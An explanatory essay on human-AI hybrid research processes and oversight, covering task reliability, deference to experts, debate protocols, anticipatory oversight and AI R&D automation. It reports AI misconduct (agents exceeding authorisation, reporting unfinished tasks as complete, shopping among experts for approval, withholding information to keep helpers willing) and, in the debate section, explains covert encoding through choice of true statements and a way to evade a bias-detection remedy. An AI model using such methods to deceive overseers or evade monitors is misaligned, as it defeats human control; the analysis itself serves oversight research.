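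If the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, because 80% success means odds of 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be 34 minutes. Its 99% horizon, where the odds are 99 to 1, would be under a minute and a half. These two calculated figures only illustrate the shape of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But a long chain of steps depends much more on this kind of reliability than on the commonly quoted 50% horizon.

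METR also looked at how a 50% success rate was spread across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task in the mixed group, three attempts at every task and a reliable way to recognise success would let it complete about 63% of the tasks, compared with 88% if it had a 50% chance on all of them. Much of its unreliability therefore came from tasks it consistently failed, which more attempts would not fix.

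GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models have much longer horizons. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell how uneven the strongest models are now. The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can discover the rules and goal of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. People can solve all of the games, though not every person solves every one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

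The *harness* behind that figure, the software that connects a model to the games, is disputed. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. OpenAI had already argued for such features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

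ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not proof that people can still do something Astra can't. The two scores suggest that a model's weak steps depend partly on what the surrounding software lets it remember. If a laboratory tests a model in one setup and then runs a month-long search in another, it may find that the model is weak at different steps.

### Errors in using an expert's answer

Handing a step to a human expert adds new ways to fail, even when the AI has no aims of its own and has correctly noticed that it should ask. It can ask the wrong question, and the answer may then be harmful as well as useless. For example, an AI might ask a chemist whether a solvent is stable at room temperature when the process heats it to 150 °C. If the chemist says yes, the records will show that an expert approved the solvent.

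It can also misread a good answer. An engineer who says to keep a tank below 5 bar probably means the reading on the gauge, which shows pressure above that of the surrounding air. Software that takes the figure as total pressure will set the limit about 1 bar too low, which is safe, but the opposite mistake would set it too high and might burst the tank.

Experiments suggest that some of what people know doesn't reach a model through written advice. *Language and Experience* (2025) compared people and models that learned to play games using written tips. The models learned better from other models' tips than from people's. This held even when a model had written its tips after studying human players' games, so the advisers' experience didn't fully explain the difference. However, the models' tips were more comprehensive, so part of the problem may be that people leave things out, rather than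 that models misunderstand them.

An AI that has understood the answer still has to decide whether to believe it. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave one language model multiple-choice questions with advice. On questions the model almost always got right without advice, placing a wrong answer with a false justification before the question raised its error rate from 1% to 67%. The model was much harder to mislead if the prompt already contained a correct worked solution. But a wrong worked solution also made the model harder to correct, and it then ignored a short note with the right answer.

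This makes it hard to decide when an AI should consult an expert. If it asks before working on a step, it may adopt the expert's mistake, and if it asks afterwards, it may overrule good advice because it has already written two pages supporting a different conclusion. Ni tested only one model, so others may behave differently.

Overruling can undo much of the benefit of asking. In the forty-step example, suppose the AI rejects the experts' answers a fifth of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and uses its own answer instead. Reliability at each weak step falls from 95% to

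$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88,$$

and the project's chance of success falls from 71% to about 57%.

Models can also give too much weight to a person's title. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that telling a model that a first-year medical student endorsed the correct answer to a medical question made almost no difference, while an endorsement from a board-certified physician raised accuracy by as much as 38 points. Wrong endorsements from senior people caused a corresponding drop in accuracy, and in one case made the model more confident in the wrong answer. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible. It is sensible to trust a physician more than a student, but a physician can still be wrong about a particular question.

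An AI can misjudge how much weight to give advice. Suppose it is 90% sure of one of two possible answers, and a source that is right 80% of the time picks the other. The odds in favour of its answer fall from 9:1 to 9:4, so its confidence should fall to about 69%. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), when a model couldn't see its earlier answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as much as such a calculation would justify, while advice that agreed with it had about the right effect. When the model could see its earlier answer, it tended to favour that answer, much as in Ni's experiment.

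Nor is there a fixed amount of trust that works for every question. Let $c$ be the model's accuracy without advice, $c_+$ its accuracy after seeing a correct suggestion, and $c_-$ its accuracy after seeing a wrong one. Advice improves the model's average accuracy only if the adviser is right more often than

$$\bar r = \frac{c - c_-}{c_+ - c_-}.$$

In one comparison in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 76% to 22%. If correct suggestions would have raised it to 95%, the source would have to be right about 74% of the time for its suggestions to help overall. This threshold changes with how well the model knows the subject. When models had only about a 10% chance of being right, eight of the nine tested did better even with a source that was always slightly wrong, perhaps because a near miss contains useful hints. When they were already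 good at a question, some gained nothing even from a source that was always right. For all nine models, the best way to decide how far to defer took into account more than the source's reliability.

Finally, the expert and the AI may share a mistake. In the 1970s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. An AI trained on their textbooks would have agreed, and both would have missed the bacterium that causes many ulcers. Agreement then creates false confidence. When two independent sources are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time, but if both learned it from the same book, it is right only 90% of the time.

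### Would more search, checking or models help?

In principle, an AI could catch many of these errors by looking further ahead, checking its work or asking other models. In Go, more search sometimes works very well. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won 81% of games when its opponent used 512 visits, but only 4% when the opponent used 4,096. But another still won 56% at 65,536 visits, and the original ring attack usually worked at 10 million. KataGo's search uses the same faulty network to judge the positions it reaches, so it may not detect the threat until it looks ahead almost to the capture.

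Checking can also find real faults in research. One reviewing agent found the gap that Lackenby later repaired in the group-theory proof. Another raised many of the right objections to the two rejected AI papers, though the agents that wrote them responded mostly with caveats. Ni found that a worked solution had the same effect whether the prompt presented it as the model's own or somebody else's. A second copy of a model that starts by reading the first copy's solution may therefore be nearly as hard to correct as the first. It is probably safer for the checker to work out its own answer first.

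Using several models helps if they fail in different situations. The ring adversary had trained only against KataGo, and without further training it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Someone who consulted all three would have seen them disagree in most of those games. Yet the programs shared the underlying weakness, and people who understood the trick could adapt it to beat each of them.

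Mistakes can also happen when choosing between the models' answers. *ExploreRepair* (2026) describes a system in which several specialised agents propose repairs for a security flaw and another agent combines them. One flaw made Synapse, a chat server, reveal details of private rooms to people who belonged to an associated group but not to the room. The right repair was to check whether the person had joined the room, but two agents checked group membership instead. The combining agent adopted their check and explicitly rejected the correct one because it seemed inconsistent with how the software treats groups, so the final repair still leaked the private details.

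A test exposed that failure. Anyone can run the repaired program and see whether it leaks. Many research steps have no such test, and finding their weak points by trial could take a lot of computing. When Tseng and colleagues alternated between attacking KataGo and training it to withstand the attacks, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the training.

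## Do people keep control of a search they only partly carry out?

A simple test can show that a repaired program still leaks private details, because everyone agrees that it shouldn't. It is harder to test whether a whole search has the right aim, because every step can work as intended and still lead to a result nobody would have chosen.

Four tests of people's control over a search are whether they set its aim, can see all of it, can redirect it and can stop it. In a hybrid process people also answer questions, so it matters who chooses them. Robin's search for an eye drug is a good test case because it was small and its developers described it in detail. For comparison, suppose a larger system runs the same search by ordering 5,000 experiments from 40 contract laboratories, none of which knows about the others.

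| Test | Robin | Hypothetical larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | The researchers, who named the disease | The researchers |
| Who chooses the questions people get? | Mostly Robin, which proposed the tests and ranked the drugs | The AI, which writes every order |
| Does anyone see the whole search? | Yes, the researchers could read all the proposals | No |
| Can a human answer change the outcome? | Yes, each round of results shaped the next | Seldom, since each result is one of 5,000 |
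| Can people stop it? | Yes, by not doing the next experiment | Yes, but no single laboratory can |

People do all the physical experiments in both versions but have much less control in the larger one, so the amount of work they do is a poor guide to how much control they have.

Even in the small version, Robin had a lot of influence over what people tested. It ranked the drugs, and the researchers took their first five from that ranking. They could have tried the drug ranked 28th but had little reason to. They could have tried a drug Robin had left out only if they had thought of it themselves.

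A condition called *tracking* gives a more precise test of whether a human answer can change the outcome. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition, which comes from philosophical work on meaningful human control. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. A laboratory could test for tracking by returning to a saved state of the search, changing an expert's answer and running the search again several times.

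This test conflicts with one of the easier ways to check a search. Spot checks on a single AI work only if a few wrong human answers don't change the result, but then a few correct objections might not change it either. One solution is to treat objections separately, so that one mistaken melting point doesn't change the result but a warning that something looks dangerous pauses the search, even if only one of 200 experts gives it. This would produce false alarms. If each expert had a 1% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one would be about 87%, so someone would need the time and authority to deal with them.

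### The case for control

Hybrid processes are arguably easier to control than fully automated ones. Human judgement enters at many points, so a bad plan has to get past many people. The AI has to put each handover into words an expert can understand, which leaves a record for others to inspect. And the AI can't finish without help, so people can stop it by refusing.

Suppose a harmful plan needs help from three experts, each with a 50% chance of noticing the harm. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is

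$$1-0.5^3 \approx 88\%.$$

That is a lot of protection from three people who were only meant to answer technical questions. But someone who sees one step out of forty may have only a 5% chance of noticing a problem, and the chance that at least one of the three notices is then 14%. The readable record has a similar weakness, because it covers the three steps that people did but may not cover the other 37.

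The AI's dependence on people gives them less control than it seems to. A car company can't build cars without steel, but steelmakers don't decide what it builds. An expert can stop the work by refusing to do it only if they know enough to want to refuse and nobody else will do it. Refusing at step 12 doesn't undo what the AI did in the first 11 steps.

An AI that needs a chemist has a reason to keep the chemist willing to help, which it could do by being honest or by leaving out whatever would make the chemist refuse. Needing someone's skill is therefore different from obeying them. A system that needs people stops at the steps it can't do, while an obedient system also stops when someone tells it to, even at steps it could do alone. A developer can test for obedience by interrupting the AI during work it can do without help. Dependence also ends once the AI learns the missing skill or its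 owner decides that asking people takes too long.

### Harmless parts of a harmful plan

Suppose an AI is planning to steal a painting from a museum. It asks a heating engineer how quickly large stone buildings cool at night, a locksmith how a certain lock behaves in the cold, and a shipping company how to pack a canvas measuring 80 by 60 cm. These are ordinary questions, and it would be odd for any of the experts to refuse to answer. Nobody sees all three questions together, though someone who did might be suspicious.

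The same thing can happen without anyone planning it. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a slot already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them, and she considers supervising students one of her main duties. The secretary also forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times. Each recipient had a reason to see it, but together the messages spread confidential work more widely than she would have allowed.

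Approving each message separately wouldn't help, since she might well have approved them all. It would also take so much of her time that there would be little point in having the secretary. Weekly totals could reveal the problem with the students, but only if someone thought to count refusals by type of person.

Telling every expert what the whole project is for would help the locksmith if the description were true. But the AI would usually write the description, and a paragraph can't cover a project with thousands of branches.

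### Do good intentions survive amplification?

Researchers argued about a version of this problem in amplification, a method in which a person splits a hard question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and a new AI learns from the result. The hope is that if the person and the assistants all mean well, the new AI will too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, doubted this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Paul Christiano's replies.

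Yudkowsky compared amplification to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room produces sensible Chinese replies. Searle argued that following the rules isn't understanding. Yudkowsky argued that the person couldn't even use the room to order food they liked, because they don't know what any of the symbols mean. Similarly, if thousands of kind people each carry out one small operation of a computer and nobody understands the program, their kindness has no effect on what it does.

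He illustrated this with a technical example. Suppose each assistant works for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. A large number of them might be able to invent an advanced method for training neural networks, but if they did it by following a procedure that none of them understood, they couldn't tell whether the method would serve a good or a bad purpose.

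Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can add up to a system with bad aims, but said his argument never assumed otherwise. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote. In his view it comes from particular kinds of optimisation (searching for whatever scores highest by some measure). His plan was to start with weak assistants that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat.

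A group of assistants could generate thousands of proposals and keep the one its members rate most highly. Yudkowsky expected this to select proposals that manipulate the raters. Christiano agreed that such a group would be dangerous even if every member meant well, and that amplification works only if it can improve results without this kind of selection. They disagreed about whether it can, and Christiano thought the way to find out was to run experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results.

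They also disagreed about how to check the AI that learns from the group. Yudkowsky used the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cube. Anyone can test whether it solves the puzzle, but it is much harder to show that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send radio signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behavior, but a copy that merely passes for human could have any property that people can't detect.

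Christiano didn't expect perfect copies, so he wanted a smarter AI to look for unwanted side effects, using access to the new AI's inner workings. He also wanted methods for finding situations in which the new AI might behave badly. He called both problems hard but saw little reason for pessimism about either. Language models have since become much better at imitating people's writing, but this does little to answer the Rubik's Cube objection, because sounding like a trustworthy person doesn't show what else a model might do.

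The later experiments on judging film reviews and summarising novels tested whether split-up work gives good answers, but not whether splitting the work preserves good intentions, so this part of the dispute remains open. A hybrid process also starts from a weaker position than Christiano's plan. He wanted every part of the system to be trustworthy from the start, whereas an expert who answers questions for a large AI may be one of the few parts that anyone has reason to trust.

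### Control over the questions

Whoever writes the questions can influence the result without changing a single answer. Suppose a chemist wrongly approves an unsafe reaction 5% of the time. If an AI asks 20 chemists separately and stops at the first yes, its chance of getting approval is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

All but one of the answers the AI received were correct, and it can truthfully report that a chemist approved the reaction. The AI need not intend to cheat. It might simply have learned that rephrasing a question often gets a more useful reply.

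This trick is easy to prevent. The laboratory can keep every question and answer, show each chemist what the others said, and let a person decide whom to ask. Questions that the AI never asks are harder to deal with. If it asks which of two solvents is safer, the expert may not think to suggest a method that needs no solvent. So people should have a way to add their own questions.

That assumes they know what to ask. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, johnswentworth (2023) thinks that in difficult fields they often won't. He is writing about research on making AI systems do what people intend, but the argument applies to any work that the person ordering it could not do. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client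 concludes that it is possible in principle.

The client in the sketch has an honest expert, but in practice someone who can't judge the work may also be unable to tell an expert from a confident fraud. They may then not notice that the project has failed, so they can't learn from the failure and try again. For example, someone might ask a language model whether people will be happy with the result of its plan, and trust the answer because a colleague examined the model's inner workings and found no sign of deception. But if the model was only predicting what text would usually follow such a question, the answer has nothing to do with the plan. johnswentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

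Several readers objected, including Jonathan Paulson, who replied that most office work is done for people who couldn't do it themselves. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, but Apple still makes them, because checking work is often much easier than doing it. johnswentworth answered that such arrangements usually succeed because the product is fairly standard, or because the person in charge could have done any single piece of the work. He mentioned an uncle in the septic-tank business who had paid someone to write a simple app and got a mess. Another reader pointed out that the uncle could tell the app was slow and full of errors without being a programmer.

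A reader called DirectedEvolution suggested that non-experts can safely order hard work only if success is easy to recognise. Landing on the moon was extremely hard, but anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed and come back. johnswentworth largely agreed. Mizuno's record-breaking networks were also easy to check, but judging the two AI-written papers that their reviewers rejected took people who knew the field. The person in charge of a hybrid process therefore needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad result, even if specialists do all the human steps. johnswentworth thought that even incomplete knowledge would help.

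### A plan can influence people before they approve it

Someone worried about losing control might have the AI only produce plans, and let people read each one and decide whether to use it. In later discussions, Yudkowsky objected that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its developers call it. A plan affects the world through the people who read it.

An AI searching for plans to cure a disease could look for plans that would work if people followed them, or for plans that people will approve. At first it might look only for plans that would work, without considering how anyone will react to reading them. But if its developers reject plans that look manipulative and adjust the system to produce fewer of them, over time they are selecting for plans that pass their own review. This may reduce manipulation, or it may make manipulation harder to spot.

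Reviewers also have to recognise dangerous plans. Many ways of achieving something difficult involve gaining money, computing power or influence, because these are useful for almost anything. A plan can therefore be dangerous even if the AI that wrote it has no goal of carrying it out.

Richard Ngo, who took the other side in one of these discussions, thought that an AI trained mainly to solve intellectual problems might lack much of what people use to pursue goals in the world. It might excel at science without being inclined to take control of anything. Yudkowsky partly agreed about mathematics. He thought an AI that only produces proofs for a computer to check would be much easier to make safe, especially if it didn't have to explain the proofs to anyone. He considered science more dangerous because it involves forming hypotheses about the world and designing experiments.

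A hybrid process is further from the safe end of this range than a system that only writes plans, because the AI explains things to people, asks them for help and depends on their reactions. The AI also can't hand over a complete plan for approval at the start. Each step depends on the last answer, so people have to keep making decisions as the search goes on.

### An honest debate with a second purpose

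A debate between two AIs is meant to keep them honest. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that an AI can win such a debate and still use it for another purpose. In their example, an AI called Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. She picks, from many true arguments, the ones that also suggest that the owner neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict on the bridge, but also forms a view on the owner's negligence, which was not the question under debate.

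Holland and colleagues separate the *task objective* $\Phi$, which here is winning the debate, from a *latent objective* $\Psi$, which is anything else that the AI wants from the exchange. The AI then chooses a strategy $\sigma$ to solve

$$\max_\sigma\; \mathbb{E}[\Phi(\sigma)+\lambda\Psi(\sigma)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Phi(\sigma)] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight the AI gives the second aim, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable performance on the task. They call this *task-admissible latent optimisation*. Suppose one strategy wins 95% of debates and never achieves the second aim, while another wins 94% and achieves it 80% of the time. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are 0.95 and 1.02, so the AI chooses the second strategy. Someone who looks only at the win rate would see a drop of one percentage point.

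Alice can send a coded message through her choice of which true statements to make. If she has two equally good pieces of evidence to choose from at each of 20 points in the debate, her choices can encode any one of $2^{20}$ (about a million) messages, which anyone who knows the code can read.

Holland and colleagues' proofs concern small inaccuracies, though, not choices among true statements. The proofs use a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice goes through a long computation and reports the probability of a certain result at each step. Bob can challenge a report that differs too much from his own estimate. Alice also has a hidden yes-or-no fact in mind. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount $\Delta$ if the fact is true and subtracts it if the fact is false.

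The protocol has to tolerate small differences because Alice and Bob both estimate the probabilities from samples. The tolerance depends on $d$, which is at least 150 and is larger for computations more sensitive to errors. If the bias $\Delta$ in each report is less than $1/(16d)$, it changes Alice's chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. With $d = 150$, this limit on the bias is about 0.04 percentage points.

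Over $T$ steps, the information that the judge could extract about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, where $\Delta$ is the bias, until all of it is available. A larger bias reveals the fact sooner but makes Alice more likely to lose, so there is a trade-off between the two objectives. At the largest bias that is safe for her when $d = 150$, $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps, so the result guarantees almost no disclosure in a short debate.

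As a partial remedy, Bob can also object that Alice's reports over the last $W$ steps have been wrong in the same direction on average, even if no single report is far enough off to challenge. This lets him catch a steady bias of $1/(d\sqrt W)$ or more, which is 1 in 15,000 when $d=150$ and $W=10{,}000$. When Alice's original claim is true, she still wins at least 60% of the time if she is honest, but at most one time in 150 if she uses such a bias.

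This remedy requires the judge to check many steps instead of one. Even the original protocol takes about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step when $d = 150$, and if the step is a human judgement, each sample is a human answer. These numbers come from a proof and aren't a recommendation, but they show how far the protocol is from practical use. Alice could also easily evade the remedy by alternating between adding and subtracting $\Delta$, starting with an addition if the hidden fact is true and a subtraction if it is false. Her average bias would be close to zero, but the pattern would still reveal the fact. Holland and colleagues claim only that the remedy limits the strategy they studied.

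They also measure how much information the debate contains, not whether it does harm. The public might be glad to learn about neglected maintenance, but Alice decided what else they would learn, and checking whether the verdict was correct wouldn't reveal that she had. Holland and colleagues don't test whether language models behave like this.

### Checking an answer can increase trust in it

These problems would matter less if people were good at noticing them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

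The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* involved 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, the participants said how confident they were in each option, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

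After about 16 hours of research each, participants chose the right answer 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted everything the AI told them. When the AI was wrong, their research on average made them more confident in its answer, though less so than when it was right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote that nothing had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so the only possible conclusion was that it was correct.

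The specially designed help mentioned earlier was a list of questions, written by the same AI, for checking its answer. The half of the participants who got this list scored 73%. When the AI's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The questions were not meant to mislead anyone, but they still sent people in unhelpful directions.

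The participants were lay people working with an AI model from 2023, and experts working in their own field would probably do better. But an expert inspecting the other 37 steps of a project is often a lay person in most of them. It would probably help if people wrote down their own answer, or at least what would change their mind, before seeing the AI's answer.

### Rules beforehand and inspection afterwards

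People are also bad at watching an automated process for a long time, because their attention drifts and odd events start to look normal. Baum and colleagues therefore suggest shifting much of the human effort from live monitoring to *anticipatory oversight*, in which people set the conditions before the AI starts, inspect what it did afterwards, and revise the conditions for the next run.

The person responsible writes what they call a *normative agenda*. For a larger version of the eye-drug search, it might contain:

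- purposes, such as finding an existing drug that could treat the disease
- limits on what the AI may do, such as ordering only from approved suppliers
- considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, such as preferring drugs that elderly patients tolerate well
- triggers for calling a person, such as an experiment that would produce something toxic, or ten orders in a row for the same unexplained purpose

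The last of these brings back live intervention, but only at points people have chosen in advance. Instructions alone are also not enough to enforce the limits. Several developers reported in 2026 that their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. Baum and colleagues want software to enforce the limits as well, for example by blocking an agent's access to tools it doesn't need.

Inspection covers the whole run instead of single actions. In the secretary example, the head of the group would see a week of refusals together and realise that she cares more about students' requests than her instructions suggested. She would then change the agenda. Baum and colleagues expect people to discover many of their own priorities this way, so they don't require a complete agenda at the start.

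This deals fairly well with harmless parts that add up to something harmful if the harm is small enough to correct later, but less well if the damage is permanent. By the time anyone inspects the secretary's messages, half a dozen people already have the manuscript. In research, the most valuable steps may also be ones that nobody thought of when writing the agenda. Calling a person for anything unfamiliar would mean calling constantly, but calling only for known dangers would miss new ones.

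The inspectors also need something they can read. Baum and colleagues say a system fails if it produces a million justifications that nobody can get through, even if each is correct. A summary would be easier to read, but if the AI writes it, the AI again chooses what people see. Baum and colleagues also cite a study of live agents in which some reported a task as complete when it wasn't. They think people should delay using a system for high-risk work if it can't meet their conditions.

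They also argue that whoever sets the agenda must answer for what the AI does, even if they were not at fault. This gives that person a good reason to write the agenda carefully, but it doesn't make them better able to understand the search. And an expert who answered one question in the middle of the search may have had no say in the agenda.

Inspectors can avoid depending entirely on the AI's summary by choosing some of the material themselves. In the drug search, they could draw a random sample of the branches the AI abandoned, read every question it sent to experts on a particular day, and ask a few of those experts what they thought their answers were for.

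## What happens to the human part as AI systems improve?

Most hybrid processes involve people mainly because the AI can't do certain steps, and there are fewer of those steps as AI systems improve. Answering an AI's questions and inspecting its abandoned branches also take people's time. Under the routing rule, an AI should stop asking even before it is as good as the expert. With the costs assumed earlier, the AI in the forty-step example would stop consulting experts once its reliability at each of the three weak steps had risen from 60% to 90%, although the experts would still be right 95% of the time. The project would then succeed about 61% of the time, compared with 71% if the AI kept asking.

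Handovers also speed up the decline, because an expert's answer to a question the AI couldn't handle is a useful example for training the next version. The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' theory gets fewer questions over time for a similar reason. Some answers are more useful for training than others, though. Knowing that a laboratory has fluorescent beads helps with one experiment, while an explanation of why a certain kind of proof fails may help with hundreds of proofs.

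Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. If that is right, fewer questions will reach people over time, and those that do will be harder.

Choosing what to do next may not stay a human strength either. Anthropic compared the next step a model chose in research sessions with the one a person chose. According to gentic.news, the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025, and a newer model's choice was better 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a narrower skill than deciding which problems matter or when to give up on an approach, where people still have the advantage, according to the same account.

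### Chess teams

Chess is the best-known case of people adding something to a machine that could already beat them. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier.

In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people enter with any help they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed the win to their method. They were good at routing, meaning they knew which program to trust in which kind of position and when to make it look deeper.

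It is harder to say when this advantage ended. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program playing alone reportedly finished ahead of the best human-computer team, but one tournament is weak evidence. In correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so a person has little chance to show that they added anything. The advantage probably became negligible sometime between the mid-2000s and the late 2010s, though it may never have fallen to zero.

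Research could go the same way as chess, but chess has fixed rules and a definite result, and programs can practise against themselves without limit. Even in Go, which shares these features, amateurs could see a threat that KataGo missed.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose human steps take 10% of a project's time, and AI makes everything else 50 times faster. The project as a whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.10+0.90/50}\approx 8.5$$

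times faster, and people now account for 85% of the time it takes. Making the AI twice as fast again would raise the figure only to 9.2, and even an infinitely fast AI could not get it above 10. Halving the time people take would raise it to 14.7. Removing the human steps altogether would raise it to about 56, so anyone in a hurry has a strong reason to do that.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had met a textbook example, with Claude producing so much code that human review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from a stock-market filing that, in the three months to September, the company's engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If a day's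 code took ten minutes to review in 2024, 45 times as much would take seven and a half hours at the same speed.

The calculation assumes that the AI does nothing while it waits. If the search has many branches, the AI can leave one with an expert and continue with the others. Then the number of questions experts can answer in a day matters more than how long each answer takes. Having other branches doesn't help when they all depend on the expert's answer, as they do when the question is what the search should aim for.

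### How much has AI taken over?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most direct public attempt to measure the human share of the work. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which goes from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads". At AL5, an AI would find a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

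The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still quoted the August figure.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. A model might give too much credit to a model's work, and written records leave out much of what people think and say. The AI's share can also rise without people doing less. If people direct 99 tasks and an AI leads one, the AI's share is 1%. If the AI then leads 35 and people still direct 99, its share is 26%.

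People oversee these agents less closely than the 26% might suggest. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The monitors select the transcripts that look most serious, which is sensible for catching known dangers but teaches people little about what the monitors miss.

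In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check, drawing on internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

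The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide ones. For example, by Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

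### Could the loop run without people?

Faster research produces better AI, which may make research faster again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep accelerating by itself, without more researchers or more computing power. In their model, $A$ measures how efficiently a company's algorithms turn computing power into capability, $\dot A$ is the rate at which $A$ improves, and $C$ is the capability of the AI. An *elasticity* $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1%. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

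$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

The first term covers the effect of past discoveries, which can make new ones easier or harder to find. The second covers the loop in which better algorithms make the AI more capable and a more capable AI finds better algorithms. Human involvement affects the elasticity $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$, which can fall as the AI improves if some research steps still need human judgement, because the extra capability doesn't help with the steps where people are the constraint.

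Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would increase productivity fourfold, compared with 2.4-fold at 9%. They think the effect has been growing. However, two of them called the calibration "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR, and much of it rests on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

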